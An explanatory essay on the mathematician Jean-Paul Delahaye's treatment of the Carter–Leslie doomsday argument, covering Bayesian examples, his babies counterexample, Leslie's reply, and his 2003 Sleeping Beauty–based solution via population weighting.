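# Jean-Paul Delahaye on the Doomsday Argument

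## What is the doomsday argument, and what did Delahaye write about it?

The doomsday argument, called "l'argument de l'Apocalypse" in French, uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. Every person has a birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, and for people alive today that rank is somewhere near 60 billion. This is a remarkably early rank if humanity survives for a very long time and trillions more people follow, but an ordinary one if humanity dies out soon. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie concluded that our rank is evidence for an early end, which makes such an end more likely than a study of wars, epidemics and other dangers would suggest.

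Jean-Paul Delahaye trained as a mathematician and was professor of computer science at Lille until he became emeritus in 2013, as he recounts in *Une interview de Jean-Paul Delahaye* (2015). He writes "Logique et calcul", a monthly column in *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Jean-Paul Delahaye*.

He presented the argument to French readers in that column in 1993. The text reappeared in 1995 as chapter 3 of his book *Logique, informatique et paradoxes*, titled *Machines, prédictions et fin du monde* ("Machines, predictions and the end of the world"). The argument is the last in the chapter's series of puzzles about prediction, and Delahaye offers a counterexample about babies. In 1996 he wrote an unpublished manuscript on models for the argument, "Recherche de modèles pour l'argument de l'Apocalypse de Carter-Leslie".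 The *Anthropic Principle Bibliography* lists it with a title and a year but no journal, and *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, by the philosopher Paul Franceschi (2009), cites it as "manuscrit". Delahaye returned to the subject in his July 2003 column, *La Belle au bois dormant, la fin du monde et les extraterrestres* ("Sleeping Beauty, the end of the world and extraterrestrials"), where he proposed a solution drawn from a puzzle about a sleeper who loses her memory between awakenings.

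Delahaye's position before 2003 is hard to determine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, counts him among the argument's "distinguished supporters", relying on what Leslie said. Delahaye's 1993 column only partly supports this. In it, he thought Leslie had fairly good answers to all the elementary criticisms, but said he hoped the reasoning would turn out to be unacceptable.

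### Bayes' rule and the neighbour's cat

Delahaye leads up to the argument with a story. He gets up on a summer night and wonders whether he left the kitchen window open, as he does half the time. When the window is open, the neighbour's cat settles on his desk 10% of the time. When it is shut, the cat is there only 0.1% of the time. He switches on the light in the study, sees the cat, and asks whether he now has good reason to think the window is open.

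Everyone agrees that he has. Common sense prefers, of two equally probable theories, the one that makes an observation ordinary to the one that makes it exceptional. Bayes' rule puts a number on this preference. It starts from the prior probability of each hypothesis, the one it has before the evidence comes in, and weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence. The result is the posterior probability. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the priors of "open" and "shut", and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ the probability of finding the cat in each case. The posterior of "open" is then

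$$P'_A = \frac{P_A Q_A}{P_A Q_A + P_B Q_B} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.001} = 0.9901$$

Seeing the cat raises "open" from 50% to 99.01%. (The box in Delahaye's book has 0.0001 in the last term of the denominator, a misprint for 0.001; the printed result is the correct one.)

The same calculation is easier to follow in whole nights. Out of 2,000 nights, the window is open on 1,000, and the cat is on the desk on 100 of those. The window is shut on the other 1,000, and the cat is there on one of them. So there are 101 nights with a cat on the desk, and the window is open on 100 of them.

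The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio $Q_A / Q_B$, which is 100 in this story, so even odds become 100 to 1. If the cat were equally likely to turn up either way, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it would not change the odds. In a second example from the 2003 column, Delahaye describes an expert player who thinks there is a 10% chance that his opponent cheats. The expert loses two games in three against a cheat but only one in a hundred against an honest player. After he loses one game, the probability that he is facing a cheat is 88.1%.

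### From the cat to humanity

In the 1993 version two theories about the future take the place of the open and the shut window. On theory A, humanity disappears before 2150. On theory B, it gets past that year and continues to multiply. The evidence, in place of the cat, is that the person doing the reasoning has known the 1990s. Delahaye estimates that if A is true, one in ten of all the humans who ever live will have known that decade. If B is true, the many people still to come bring the share down to one in 1,000. He gives theory A a prior of 1%, which he calls optimistic, and theory B the other 99%. Bayes' rule then gives

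$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = 0.5025$$

The reasoner raises his estimate of the chance of an early end from 1% to 50.25% just by taking into account that he is alive in the 1990s.

The two shares, 10% and 0.1%, are the same as in the cat story, so the evidence again favours A by a factor of 100. Only the starting odds differ, and here odds of 1 to 99 for A become 100 to 99. The same people know the 1990s whichever theory is true, so a share 100 times smaller means a total population 100 times larger. Delahaye remarks that a longer or more crowded future makes the shift bigger. If only one human in 100,000 had known the 1990s on theory B, the probability of A would rise from 1% to 99%.

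These numbers probably come from Leslie. Franceschi's *Une Solution pour l'Argument de l'Apocalypse* (1998) opens with the same date, shares and 1% figure, and refers to Leslie's 1992 article in the journal *Mind*.

Ten years later Delahaye dropped the decade and reasoned from birth rank directly. Theory A now has humanity ending before 2050, after about 100 billion people ($10^{11}$) in all. On theory B the end comes much later and the total is 100,000 billion ($10^{14}$). He supposes that the sciences, taken together, give each theory a prior of 1/2. The evidence E is "my birth rank is below 100 billion". On theory A this is bound to be true. On theory B it puts the reasoner in the first thousandth of humanity, so its probability is 1/1,000, and the posterior of the early end is

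$$\frac{1 \times 1/2}{1 \times 1/2 + 1/1000 \times 1/2} = 0.999$$

The probability of the long future has dropped from 50% to 0.1%. Using an exact rank gives the same result. Franceschi takes a rank of 60 billion, which has a probability of 1 in $10^{11}$ on the first theory and 1 in $10^{14}$ on the second, so the ratio is still 1,000.

This change from prior to posterior is the Bayesian shift. Delahaye notes that it always favours the early end, whatever the numbers and even with more than two theories. Bostrom points out one exception, which is someone who was already certain which theory is true. The size of the posterior depends on the prior. Bostrom gives an example in which a total of 200 billion humans has a prior of 5% and a total of 200 trillion has the remaining 95%, and the smaller total ends up at about 98%. But a reader who initially gave the early end one chance in a million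 would, with the same factor of 1,000, end at only one in a thousand. Leslie therefore stressed that the argument does not show that doom will strike soon. He took it as a reason to work harder at reducing the risks, which would improve the odds.

An "early end" need not be a catastrophe, because the argument concerns how many people are still to come and does not directly concern dates. Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, gives two ways that number could stay small: a sudden cut-off caused by something like a global war, or a gentle, controlled decline in population. Delahaye's two theories tie each total to an early or a late extinction, so they don't allow for a gentle decline.

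### The two urns

Defenders of the argument often present it through an analogy, the two-urn model. In Franceschi's version, which he adapts from Bostrom, an opaque urn contains either 10 balls or 1,000, numbered from 1 upwards, and a fair coin toss decided which. You draw a ball at random and it is number 5. The chance of drawing that ball was 1/10 if the urn held 10 balls and 1/1,000 if it held 1,000, so the ratio is again 100, and the probability that the urn holds only 10 balls rises from 50% to 99%. Nobody disputes this calculation. Every number in an urn of 10 balls is low, but drawing such a low number from an urn of 1,000 would be a striking coincidence.

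The doomsday argument replaces the balls with all the humans who will ever live, and the number 5 with your birth rank. This step is legitimate only if you may treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, past, present and future. Without that assumption, there is no reason to say that a rank below 100 billion had only one chance in 1,000 on theory B. The set of beings among whom you count yourself as a random member is called the reference class, and here it is the whole human species, including people who do not yet exist. Bostrom writes, "The calculation is not the argument". The formula is a theorem and the priors can be almost anything, but the surprising conclusion depends on the random draw.

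Leslie supports the assumption with the rule of thumb that, without evidence to the contrary, one should think of one's own position as fairly typical. Carter, in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, gives comparable individuals in our civilisation comparable weight in advance, which makes it unlikely that any of us belongs to an exceptionally early generation. Both connect this with the anthropic principle, which Delahaye summarises as the claim that an observer should expect to be where observers are possible. Delahaye considers this obvious. Leslie generalises it to the much stronger claim that an observer should expect to be where observers are *most probable*, which one can reject while accepting the original principle.

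Franceschi reports that William Eckhardt, George Sowers and Elliott Sober have all objected to the argument on the grounds that a person's birth rank simply follows from the time of birth, and that no mechanism assigns times of birth at random. The dispute continues. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), someone who knows her birth rank can use it to rule out totals smaller than that rank, but can infer nothing further from it about how many people will come after her.

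### How the argument reached print

Carter put the argument forward in a lecture in 1983 but left the details out of the written version, which appeared that year in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. Delahaye wonders whether Carter was afraid of shocking people or was not quite convinced that the reasoning was sound. Bostrom reports that Leslie heard about the idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and was the first to set it out clearly in print. Leslie's article "Risking the world's end" came out in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989, according to the reference list in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. For a detailed defence, Delahaye referred his readers to Leslie's July 1992 article in *Mind*. Leslie's book on the subject, *The End of the World*, followed in 1996.

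The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott developed his own version independently of Carter and Leslie and published it in *Nature* in 1993. His version replaces the comparison of two theories with the assumption that the present moment falls at random within the lifetime of whatever one is observing, such as the Berlin Wall or the human species. There is then a 95% chance that the present lies in the middle 95% of that lifetime. If 2.5% of the lifetime has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past, and if 97.5% has passed, it will be 1/39 as long. For humanity, the unit is births rather than years because the population has grown so much. With 60 billion births so far, the method predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

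Delahaye, who saw Gott's article just in time to mention it, described it as a rather different presentation that pointed to the same conclusion. The difference matters more than he suggested, because Gott's formula ignores prior probabilities. It gives the same forecast for a monument whether or not someone has packed it with explosives, a defect that Bostrom considers fatal. Leslie's version starts with the probabilities that ordinary evidence suggests and then adjusts them. Delahaye discussed this version in both columns.

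Delahaye wrote in 1993 that almost everyone who hears the argument rejects it at once, and that the conclusion upsets them more than the reasoning. He warned readers that they were very unlikely to find an objection Leslie had not already rebutted, and he printed Leslie's address at the University of Guelph in Ontario for those who thought they had one. In the 2003 column, he recalled that *Pour la Science* had received dozens of letters proposing solutions.

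## What did Delahaye object to in 1993, and how did Leslie reply?

Delahaye made two remarks of his own rather than go through the criticisms others had already made of Leslie. He said that the argument draws a very large conclusion from very little, and that the same reasoning gives a plainly false answer when a baby applies it to its own life.

### A large conclusion from almost nothing

In *Machines, prédictions et fin du monde*, Delahaye complains that the argument relies on "moyens dérisoires" (paltry means) because it uses no new material fact, such as a count of warheads or the discovery of a virus. Yet its conclusion concerns the near future, and in practice means we should take the risks of nuclear weapons, pollution and epidemics more seriously than we would without the argument.

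Delahaye had made the same complaint a few pages earlier about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a fairy who is never wrong fills two boxes according to which ones she predicts you will open, and two apparently sound arguments give opposite advice. One can conclude that nobody can predict human choices and then, because an isolated computer is always predictable, that no computer will ever reason as we do. Delahaye thought it absurd that such a slight puzzle could prove in advance that artificial intelligence must fail. He was certain there was a trick somewhere, although he could not say what it was.

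This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute anything. In probability, a little arithmetic can overturn a firm opinion about a concrete matter. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (1999), a review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If a woman picked at random tests positive, her chance of having the disease is below 1%, because among 10,000 people about 100 healthy ones test positive alongside the one who has it. Most people, including many doctors, think she is probably ill. Greenberg thinks the doomsday argument is unsound, but he warns against dismissing it just because it is armchair reasoning.

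The disease example starts from measured frequencies, though, while the doomsday argument assumes a random draw that nobody has measured. So the disproportion at least suggests where to look for a mistake.

Some reviewers of Leslie put the worry in causal terms, asking how an abstract argument about probability could influence concrete processes. In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Robert Northcott considers this less decisive than an objection of his own. It is also easy to answer, because the argument is supposed to change our estimate of the danger, not the danger itself. Similarly, Delahaye learns something about his kitchen window from the neighbour's cat, even though the cat doesn't open it.

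### The babies paradox

The second remark is what made Delahaye hope that Leslie's reasoning was unacceptable. Suppose that 1% of babies die in their first year and that the other 99% live for 70 years on average. (He says that these figures are not exact for France but are close to the real ones.) A baby less than a year old now copies Leslie. Being in one's first year is ordinary for a human who never reaches a first birthday. For a human who lives 70 years it is exceptional, because only one year in 70 is the first. The baby therefore raises its 1% risk of dying within the year:

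$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 1/70} = 0.4142$$

The odds have risen from 1:99 to 70:99, so the baby has serious reason to fear that it will not live to its first birthday.

The calculation follows the same steps as the doomsday argument, with death in infancy in place of extinction before 2150 and the first year of life in place of the 1990s. Both start from a prior of 1%. The final probability is 41.42% for death in infancy and 50.25% for extinction before 2150. The results differ only because an early end makes the evidence 70 times more likely in the baby's case and 100 times more likely in humanity's.

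With babies, however, we can check the answer. Delahaye calls the conclusion absurd, since 99% of babies reach their first birthday. If 1,000 babies all reasoned like Leslie, they would together expect about 414 deaths in their first year, when only 10 of them would die. Delahaye doesn't say which step is wrong. But the example shows that this reasoning can fail even when every figure put into it is correct, and anyone who accepts it for humanity has to explain why humanity is different.

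Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, credits the idea to Delahaye's unpublished manuscript of 1996, although it had already appeared in the 1993 column. He discusses a version by two later critics, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, in which a reader counts the minutes lived since first learning that the argument could apply to a life span, and is supposed to conclude that death will come before the end of the article. Bostrom answers that the chance of dying in the next half-hour is so small to begin with that even a considerable shift would not make death likely. This answers Korb and Oliver but not Delahaye's example of the baby, who starts from the correct prior and still ends up with a risk about 41 times too high. Bostrom himself thinks that allowing even a modest shift in an individual's life expectancy concedes too much.

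### Leslie's reply

Delahaye, who had been writing long letters to Leslie, put the paradox to him. According to Delahaye, Leslie agreed that the probability for the baby should stay at 1%, but said extinction was different because its starting probability is a subjective assessment of the dangers humanity faces today. Leslie argued that we are entitled to revise a rough estimate of that kind, whereas the figure for babies comes from objective statistical studies. Delahaye left his readers to decide whether this answer was satisfactory.

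Whether a prior is objective or subjective doesn't by itself determine whether a revision is justified. Bayes' rule shifts objective priors as readily as subjective ones. In the two-urn model, a coin toss makes the prior about as objective as a probability can be, and drawing a low ball still shifts it. Having only a rough prior wouldn't justify the baby's revision either. Suppose nobody kept statistics and a midwife guessed that the baby's risk was about 1%. The baby would have no better reason than before to move to 41.42%, because the midwife's guess was about babies.

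Uncertainty about the prior doesn't change the size of the shift either. Someone who finds 0.5% and 1.5% equally credible as the chance of an early end has an overall prior of 1%, which the formula raises to 50.25%, just as it would a precise 1%.

Northcott's objection offers Leslie some support. He imagines that astronomers all agree an asteroid has a 0.5 probability of hitting the Earth within days and killing everyone. He argues that such a well-founded estimate "trumps" the doomsday argument and that nobody should adjust it. He says the argument would lower the risk estimate because it leads us to expect a future much longer than a few days, whereas Leslie's formula would raise it. Either change contradicts the astronomers. In a stronger version, a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes decides whether the Earth survives, so adjusting the 0.5 means disagreeing with a law of physics.

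Northcott concludes that the argument can be of interest only where the empirical estimates are uncertain, which is close to Leslie's distinction between babies and doom. But he does not treat uncertainty as sufficient. Even when an estimate is uncertain, one needs a reason to revise it upwards and by so much.

### What the prior already contains

The better distinction between the baby and the urn is what each prior already takes into account. The coin toss fixes the odds for the urn before anyone draws a ball, so the number on the ball is new information. The 1% is a statistic about newborns, so it already accounts for the person being at the start of life. The baby counts that fact twice when it adds "I am in my first year".

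Leslie's argument needs a prior like the one for the urn. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that we should base it on the available empirical information while ignoring, for the moment, what we know about our birth rank. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, denies that our ordinary estimates leave out this knowledge. He argues that we can use the probabilities science supplies to make predictions only because we know when we live relative to the events in question. Delahaye's 1% fits this account, since it covers the dangers from 1993 to 2150 and someone who had forgotten the date could not use it unadjusted. According to Dieks, forgetting the date should change our degrees of belief drastically, and learning it again cancels the change.

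On this view, the 1% for doom is like the 1% for babies, and it doesn't matter that one is a guess and the other a statistic. Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, had already called the argument "formally valid, but ineffective". It relates a prior to a posterior but doesn't determine what either should be. If our 1% already takes the date into account, it is the posterior, and there is nothing left to update. Greenberg makes the related point in the London Review of Books that both hypotheses start from the present, so the person reasoning is certain to be alive then whichever is true.

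### Where the baby goes wrong

The following calculation uses Delahaye's figures and counts a life that ends in infancy as one full year. It does not appear in Delahaye's article or in Leslie's reply as Delahaye reports it.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one dies in the first year and contributes one year of life, while the other 99 live 70 years each and contribute 6,930. If one year is drawn at random from the total of 6,931, regardless of whether it comes early or late in a life, the chance that it belongs to the short life is 1 in 6,931, or about 0.014%. This is the right prior for someone who doesn't know their age, and it is far below the 1% of people who have short lives.

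Next comes the news that the year is somebody's first. This is certain if the life is short and has a probability of 1/70 if it is long, just as the baby said. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 70 \times 1/70} = 0.01$$

The 70 and the 1/70 cancel, so the risk is 1% again. Counting gives the same result, because the 6,931 years include 100 first years, one per person, and one of those belongs to the person who dies.

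So the baby's error is to combine the 1/70, which makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know which year of life they are in, with the 1%, which holds for someone who does. The cancellation works for a life of any length, because every life has one first year. In 2003 Delahaye called the extra weight that the longer alternative gets in such cases a magnifying effect, and he built his solution on it.

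If the same correction applies to humanity, it turns 50.25% back into 1%, but it is hard to tell whether it applies. The long lives in the calculation exist, and mortality tables give their proportion. Bostrom describes a case in which the same would be true of species. Suppose we knew of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each, and knew that ours was one of them. Most people would then live in a large civilisation, which multiplies the odds that ours is large by 1,000. Learning that we are among the first 200 billion members of our own divides those odds by 1,000, cancelling the increase. Bostrom credits Dieks with pointing this out first.

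Bostrom thinks our case differs from the baby's because we know of no such civilisations. The baby ignores "outsiders", the other people whose lives ought to be in the calculation, and it knows roughly how many of them die young. Somebody who suspects that there are other civilisations, but doesn't know what share of them stay small, can't cancel the shift in this way. For them, the argument would be a reason to think that small civilisations are more common than we had supposed. This is a better defence than the one Leslie gave Delahaye, but Leslie could hardly have used it, because he rejected the rule against leaving out outsiders.

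Dieks would not need to find any outsiders, because he thinks the ordinary risk estimate already accounts for the date. Bostrom replies in *An annotated preprint archive*, his list of papers on the subject, that one can choose priors that make the posterior come out normal. But those priors would follow the Self-Indication Assumption, the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, and he calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of it. Dieks says his result does not require that assumption. The babies paradox can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that an early position is not always evidence of an early end. Leslie conceded this when he agreed that the baby should stay at 1%.

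### Supporter or critic?

In a footnote to the chapter *The Doomsday Argument* in *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom lists Delahaye as a supporter of the argument, on Leslie's word. Delahaye is the only computer scientist on the list, and the others are philosophers and physicists. In the next chapter, however, Bostrom cites Delahaye's 1996 manuscript in a list of objections to the argument.

Both entries are understandable. Delahaye remarked in 1993, seemingly from experience, that people start to doubt your sanity if you insist on taking the argument seriously, and Leslie may have counted a correspondent who thought well of his replies to critics as an ally. But although Delahaye had not yet found the mistake in the reasoning, he hoped that it would fail and published a counterexample to it, so "supporter" is too strong.

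His readers were more confident. In July 2003 Delahaye recalled in Pour la Science that many of the solutions they had sent in were "normative". In these, readers declared that one has no right to reason with probabilities when time is involved, or that the notion of a human being is too vague for such reasoning. He wrote that forbidding oneself to reason was too easy a way to reassure oneself. He also found these solutions unsatisfactory because they restrict the use of probability and don't match what people generally accept.

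In the example of the babies, a ban on time would rule out the correct answer of 1% along with the wrong one. Vagueness about who counts as human makes little difference for the past. Adding ten billion early ancestors to both of the totals that Delahaye used in 2003 would lower the factor in favour of an early end from 1,000 to about 910. The vagueness matters more for the future, where one has to decide whether greatly altered descendants still count, but one can calculate after deciding. To satisfy Delahaye, a solution would have to let Leslie do his calculation and then find the mistake in it.

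## How does Delahaye's 2003 solution cancel the argument, and what does it cost?

Delahaye's solution, in the July 2003 issue of Pour la Science, keeps Leslie's calculation and adds a step before it. Anyone who exists should first favour the theory with more people in it, which exactly cancels the later shift towards an early end. He takes this step from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability and memory loss that Elga had answered in the same way in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000).

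### Two answers and two bets

On Sunday evening, while Beauty sleeps, experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake and interview her on Monday. If it lands tails, they do the same on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake and interview her again on Tuesday. She knows these rules but can't tell which day it is. At each interview they ask her how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

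Her first answer is 1/2. The coin is fair, she knew on Sunday that she would wake up, and she has learned nothing new by waking. Then she imagines 100 weeks of the experiment. The coin lands heads in about 50 of them, with one waking each, and tails in the other 50, with two wakings each. Heads is the right answer at 50 of the 150 wakings, so she changes her answer to 1/3. Philosophers call people who answer 1/2 halfers and people who answer 1/3 thirders.

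Delahaye then supposes that Beauty wins 1,000 euros at every waking if she names the right side of the coin. Over 100 weeks, always saying "heads" earns her about 50,000 euros and always saying "tails" about 100,000, which seems to confirm that tails is twice as probable. She would pay 650 euros each time to play, because her average win is 666.

The laboratory's director finds this too expensive and changes the rules. After tails, the laboratory now offers the bet only on Monday, although it still interviews Beauty on Tuesday. Either answer then earns about 50,000 euros in 100 weeks, which seems to confirm 1/2. But when the interviewer asks for her probabilities, she doesn't know whether a bet will follow. Her situation at that moment is the same under both sets of rules, so her answer ought to be the same.

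### Filters and magnifying glasses

Delahaye describes a third experiment, the "protocol without Tuesday". After heads, the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday. After tails, they toss the coin again and wake her only if it lands tails a second time. In 100 experiments she therefore wakes about 50 times after heads and 25 times after tails. If she reasons that the coin is fair and always bets on tails, she wins 25,000 euros, when she could have won 50,000 by betting on heads. She should give heads a probability of 2/3 when she wakes.

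Delahaye calls this a filter effect, because the protocol hides half of the tails results from her. His other example is a fisherman on a lake where half the fish are shorter than 5 centimetres. If half of the small fish slip through his net, two thirds of his catch will be longer than 5 centimetres.

The original experiment has the opposite distortion, a magnifying effect ("effet de loupe"), since Beauty sees every tails result twice. Surveys can produce it too. Three families with one, two and three children have two on average, but if you ask the six children how many children their family has, the average answer is 2.33, because the largest family answers three times. Delahaye calls both filters and magnifying glasses "probabilistic anamorphoses", after the distorted pictures that look right only from a certain angle.

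The filter and the magnifying glass are less alike than their shared name suggests. With the filter, Beauty was certain to wake after heads and had only an even chance of waking after tails, so by Bayes' rule waking favours heads by 2 to 1. In the original experiment she was certain to wake either way, so the ratio is 1 and the usual calculation leaves heads at 1/2. This is the halfers' argument, and calling the set-up a magnifying glass doesn't answer it.

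Thirders have answered it in different ways. Elga agrees that Beauty receives no new information, but points out that her new uncertainty about the date matters. If it is Monday, heads has a probability of 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, heads is impossible, so her overall probability of heads must be below 1/2. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) holds that she does learn something, because she is not always awake during the two days. It treats the four combinations of coin and day as equally likely, and she is asleep in one of them, heads on Tuesday. On this reading the magnifying glass is another filter, because finding herself awake rules out that combination and leaves three, of which one is heads.

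Delahaye warned his readers that not all specialists accepted 1/3, and some still don't. Bostrom has proposed a "hybrid model" as an alternative to both 1/3 and 1/2, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 while acknowledging that 1/3 is the dominant position.

### What the director's bet tells Beauty

If Beauty should say 1/3, the director's bet still needs explaining. Delahaye's answer is that the offer is itself a piece of information. The laboratory never offers this bet on a Tuesday, so Beauty now knows that it is Monday. The offer was certain after heads, and after tails it comes at only one waking in two. Bayes' rule gives

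$$\frac{1/3 \times 1}{1/3 \times 1 + 2/3 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Beauty therefore says 1/3 when the interviewer asks her and 1/2 a moment later when she is offered the bet, and the winnings are consistent with both answers.

This removes the apparent contradiction between the two bets, but it doesn't prove that 1/3 is right. A halfer who remembers that a bet on tails pays twice will also choose tails under the first set of rules. She will also pay the 650 euros, because she gains 700 euros over two wakings after tails and loses 650 after heads, an average gain of 25 euros a week.

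In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) finds the same agreement when Beauty stakes a fraction of her wealth at even odds and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments. She should bet a third of it on tails at each waking, whether she calculates per experiment with 1/2 or per waking with 1/3. Halfers and thirders bet differently if they judge each bet separately by its effect on the growth of their wealth. A bookmaker can then offer a halfer a series of bets that each look good to her but together lose her a little after heads and about a ninth of her money after tails. Abramowitz proves that no such series exists against a thirder. This is an advantage for 1/3, though a halfer can avoid the trap by planning all her bets together on Sunday.

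### Three steps for humanity

Delahaye replaces heads with the early end of humanity (theory A) and tails with the long future (theory B), which has 1,000 times as many people. Leslie reasons like a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2, learns that it is Monday, and raises that probability to 2/3. She has forgotten the magnifying effect, which Delahaye calls a serious oversight. The correct reasoning has three steps.

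| Step | Beauty: heads | Humanity: theory A |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking one's own situation into account | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After allowing for the magnifying effect | 1/3 | 1/1001 |
| After learning "it is Monday" or "my rank is below 100 billion" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second step, the probability of theory B rises to 1000/1001, because theory B has 1,000 times as many people one could be. In the third step, Leslie's factor of 1,000 in favour of theory A makes the two theories equally probable again. The 99.9% probability of an early end came from taking the third step without the second.

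Delahaye says that the compensation is exact whatever the numbers, and this is easy to show. Let theory $i$ have the prior $p_i$ and a total of $N_i$ people. Weighting by population multiplies $p_i$ by $N_i$. The chance of having a particular birth rank $r$ is then $1/N_i$ on every theory with at least $r$ people, and zero on the others. The posterior is

$$P(i \mid r) = \frac{p_i N_i \times 1/N_i}{\sum_{N_j \ge r} p_j N_j \times 1/N_j} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{N_j \ge r} p_j}$$

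Theories with fewer than $r$ people are ruled out, and the rest keep their original proportions. The only condition is that the expected total, $\sum p_j N_j$, is finite. Otherwise the probabilities in the second step can't add up to 1.

Kopf, Krtouš and Page had proved this result nine years earlier in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) and illustrated it with two roads. Suppose one has 10 houses and the other 1,000. A house picked at random from all 1,010 is almost certainly on the long road. But if it turns out to be the fifth house from the north end, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one fifth house. In the same way, under each theory about humanity, exactly one person has your birth rank.

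The cancellation leaves you with the prior you started with, so it doesn't reassure someone who already thought the danger was high. Kopf and colleagues also conceded that they had not shown that the doomsday argument is absolutely wrong. Their proof starts from the probability that a history of a given length occurs, without assuming that you are in it. If you start instead from the probability that you find yourself in a history of that length, your prior already includes the weighting, and you need Leslie's step to remove it. They considered the first starting point more basic.

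### An idea with several authors

Delahaye's second step is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), in the form that weights each hypothesis in proportion to its number of observers. The assumption, which Bostrom named, predates Delahaye's 2003 solution. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković trace it to a 1992 article by Dieks, who used it, "albeit not very transparently". They credit Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the cancellation is exact, and believe that the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock found this independently in work published in 1999. The physicist Ken Olum defended the assumption at length in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, written in 2000 and published in 2002.

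Delahaye's bibliography lists Bostrom's book and the online archive that held several of these papers, but none of the papers themselves. He himself contributed the approach based on Beauty's bets and the comparison with filters, which let a reader of a popular magazine follow the whole calculation.

### Is humanity in Beauty's position?

Delahaye calls the Sleeping Beauty problem and the doomsday argument "formally equivalent", and arithmetically they are. If tails gave Beauty 1,000 wakings, her probabilities would match those in the doomsday argument at every step. He found it amusing that people divided about evenly over Beauty while almost everyone rejected Leslie's reasoning. Dieks also connects the two problems. He argues that thirders should think the doomsday argument ineffective and that halfers should agree that doom is near, although he thinks the halfers are wrong.

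But Beauty exists however the coin lands. Tails only gives her extra wakings, whereas theory B adds people who will never exist if theory A is true. To favour B because I exist, I have to assume that I might not have existed and that a larger humanity gave me a better chance of existing. Leslie had already rejected this assumption in a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote. He thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls" hoping for a body, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were.

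Olum makes the disagreement precise with two experiments. In the first, which gives Delahaye's answer, an experimenter draws people at random from a large pool, ten if a coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If she picks you, tails is 100 times as probable as heads. If you then find that your room number is 10 or lower, the odds return to even. In the second, which gives Leslie's answer, she has decided in advance to include you whatever the coin does. Your being there is therefore not evidence about the coin, and a room number of 10 or lower makes heads 99% probable.

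Olum thinks our situation resembles the first case, because everyone in it can reason in the same way. In the second case, at most ten people can have been guaranteed a place, so after tails at least 990 others must start from different information. Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, likewise objects to models in which my existence is guaranteed from the start. If there will be either one or two trillion people, he asks why the smaller total shouldn't leave me with an even chance of never existing. I would then have the same chance of being among the first trillion on both hypotheses, so learning that I am among them would not favour either.

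Beauty's case is awkward support for this view because she resembles the person with the guaranteed place. The protocol without Tuesday, in which she may sleep through Monday, is closer to a world where one might not have existed.

The supporting arguments for 1/3 don't carry over easily either. One counts wakings over 100 weeks, which corresponds to counting people across 100 humanities, half short-lived and half long-lived. Olum reports that Leslie accepts that his argument fails there, but thinks that what holds for many repetitions doesn't settle a case that occurs once. Elga assumes that Beauty should say 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin that evening, and he derives 1/3 from that. The corresponding assumption for humanity is that people who know their birth rank should keep the ordinary estimate of the danger, which Leslie denies.

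So the SIA needs arguments of its own, and Olum has several. In one, God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion people on tails or some smaller number $N$ on heads. If $N$ is zero, anyone who exists can be sure of tails. On Leslie's view, the probability of heads before you know your room number is 1/2 whenever $N$ is at least 1, then drops suddenly to zero when $N$ is zero. With the SIA's weighting, it declines smoothly as $N$ shrinks. The smooth decline counts in Olum's favour, though a defender of Leslie can reply that the difference between some observers and none really is abrupt.

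### The extraterrestrials

Delahaye wrote that his three steps settle the supposed paradox "définitivement", but the last part of his article discusses what he called an annoying consequence. Suppose the laws of physics make life either rare, with an average of one life-bearing planet per galaxy (theory A), or common, with a billion per galaxy (theory B), and that each theory has a probability of 1/2 based on general scientific knowledge. If our existence favours the more populous theory, the probability of A falls to 1 in 1,000,000,001. We could then be almost certain that there are extraterrestrials in our galaxy without looking for them.

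Our birth rank cancelled the weighting toward a large humanity because it counted against one by the same factor that our existence had counted for it. We know of no fact about the Earth that would cancel the weighting here. To restore even odds, astronomers would need an observation a billion times more probable if life is rare. Delahaye also counts planets where the SIA counts observers, so his argument works only if life leads to observers equally often on both theories.

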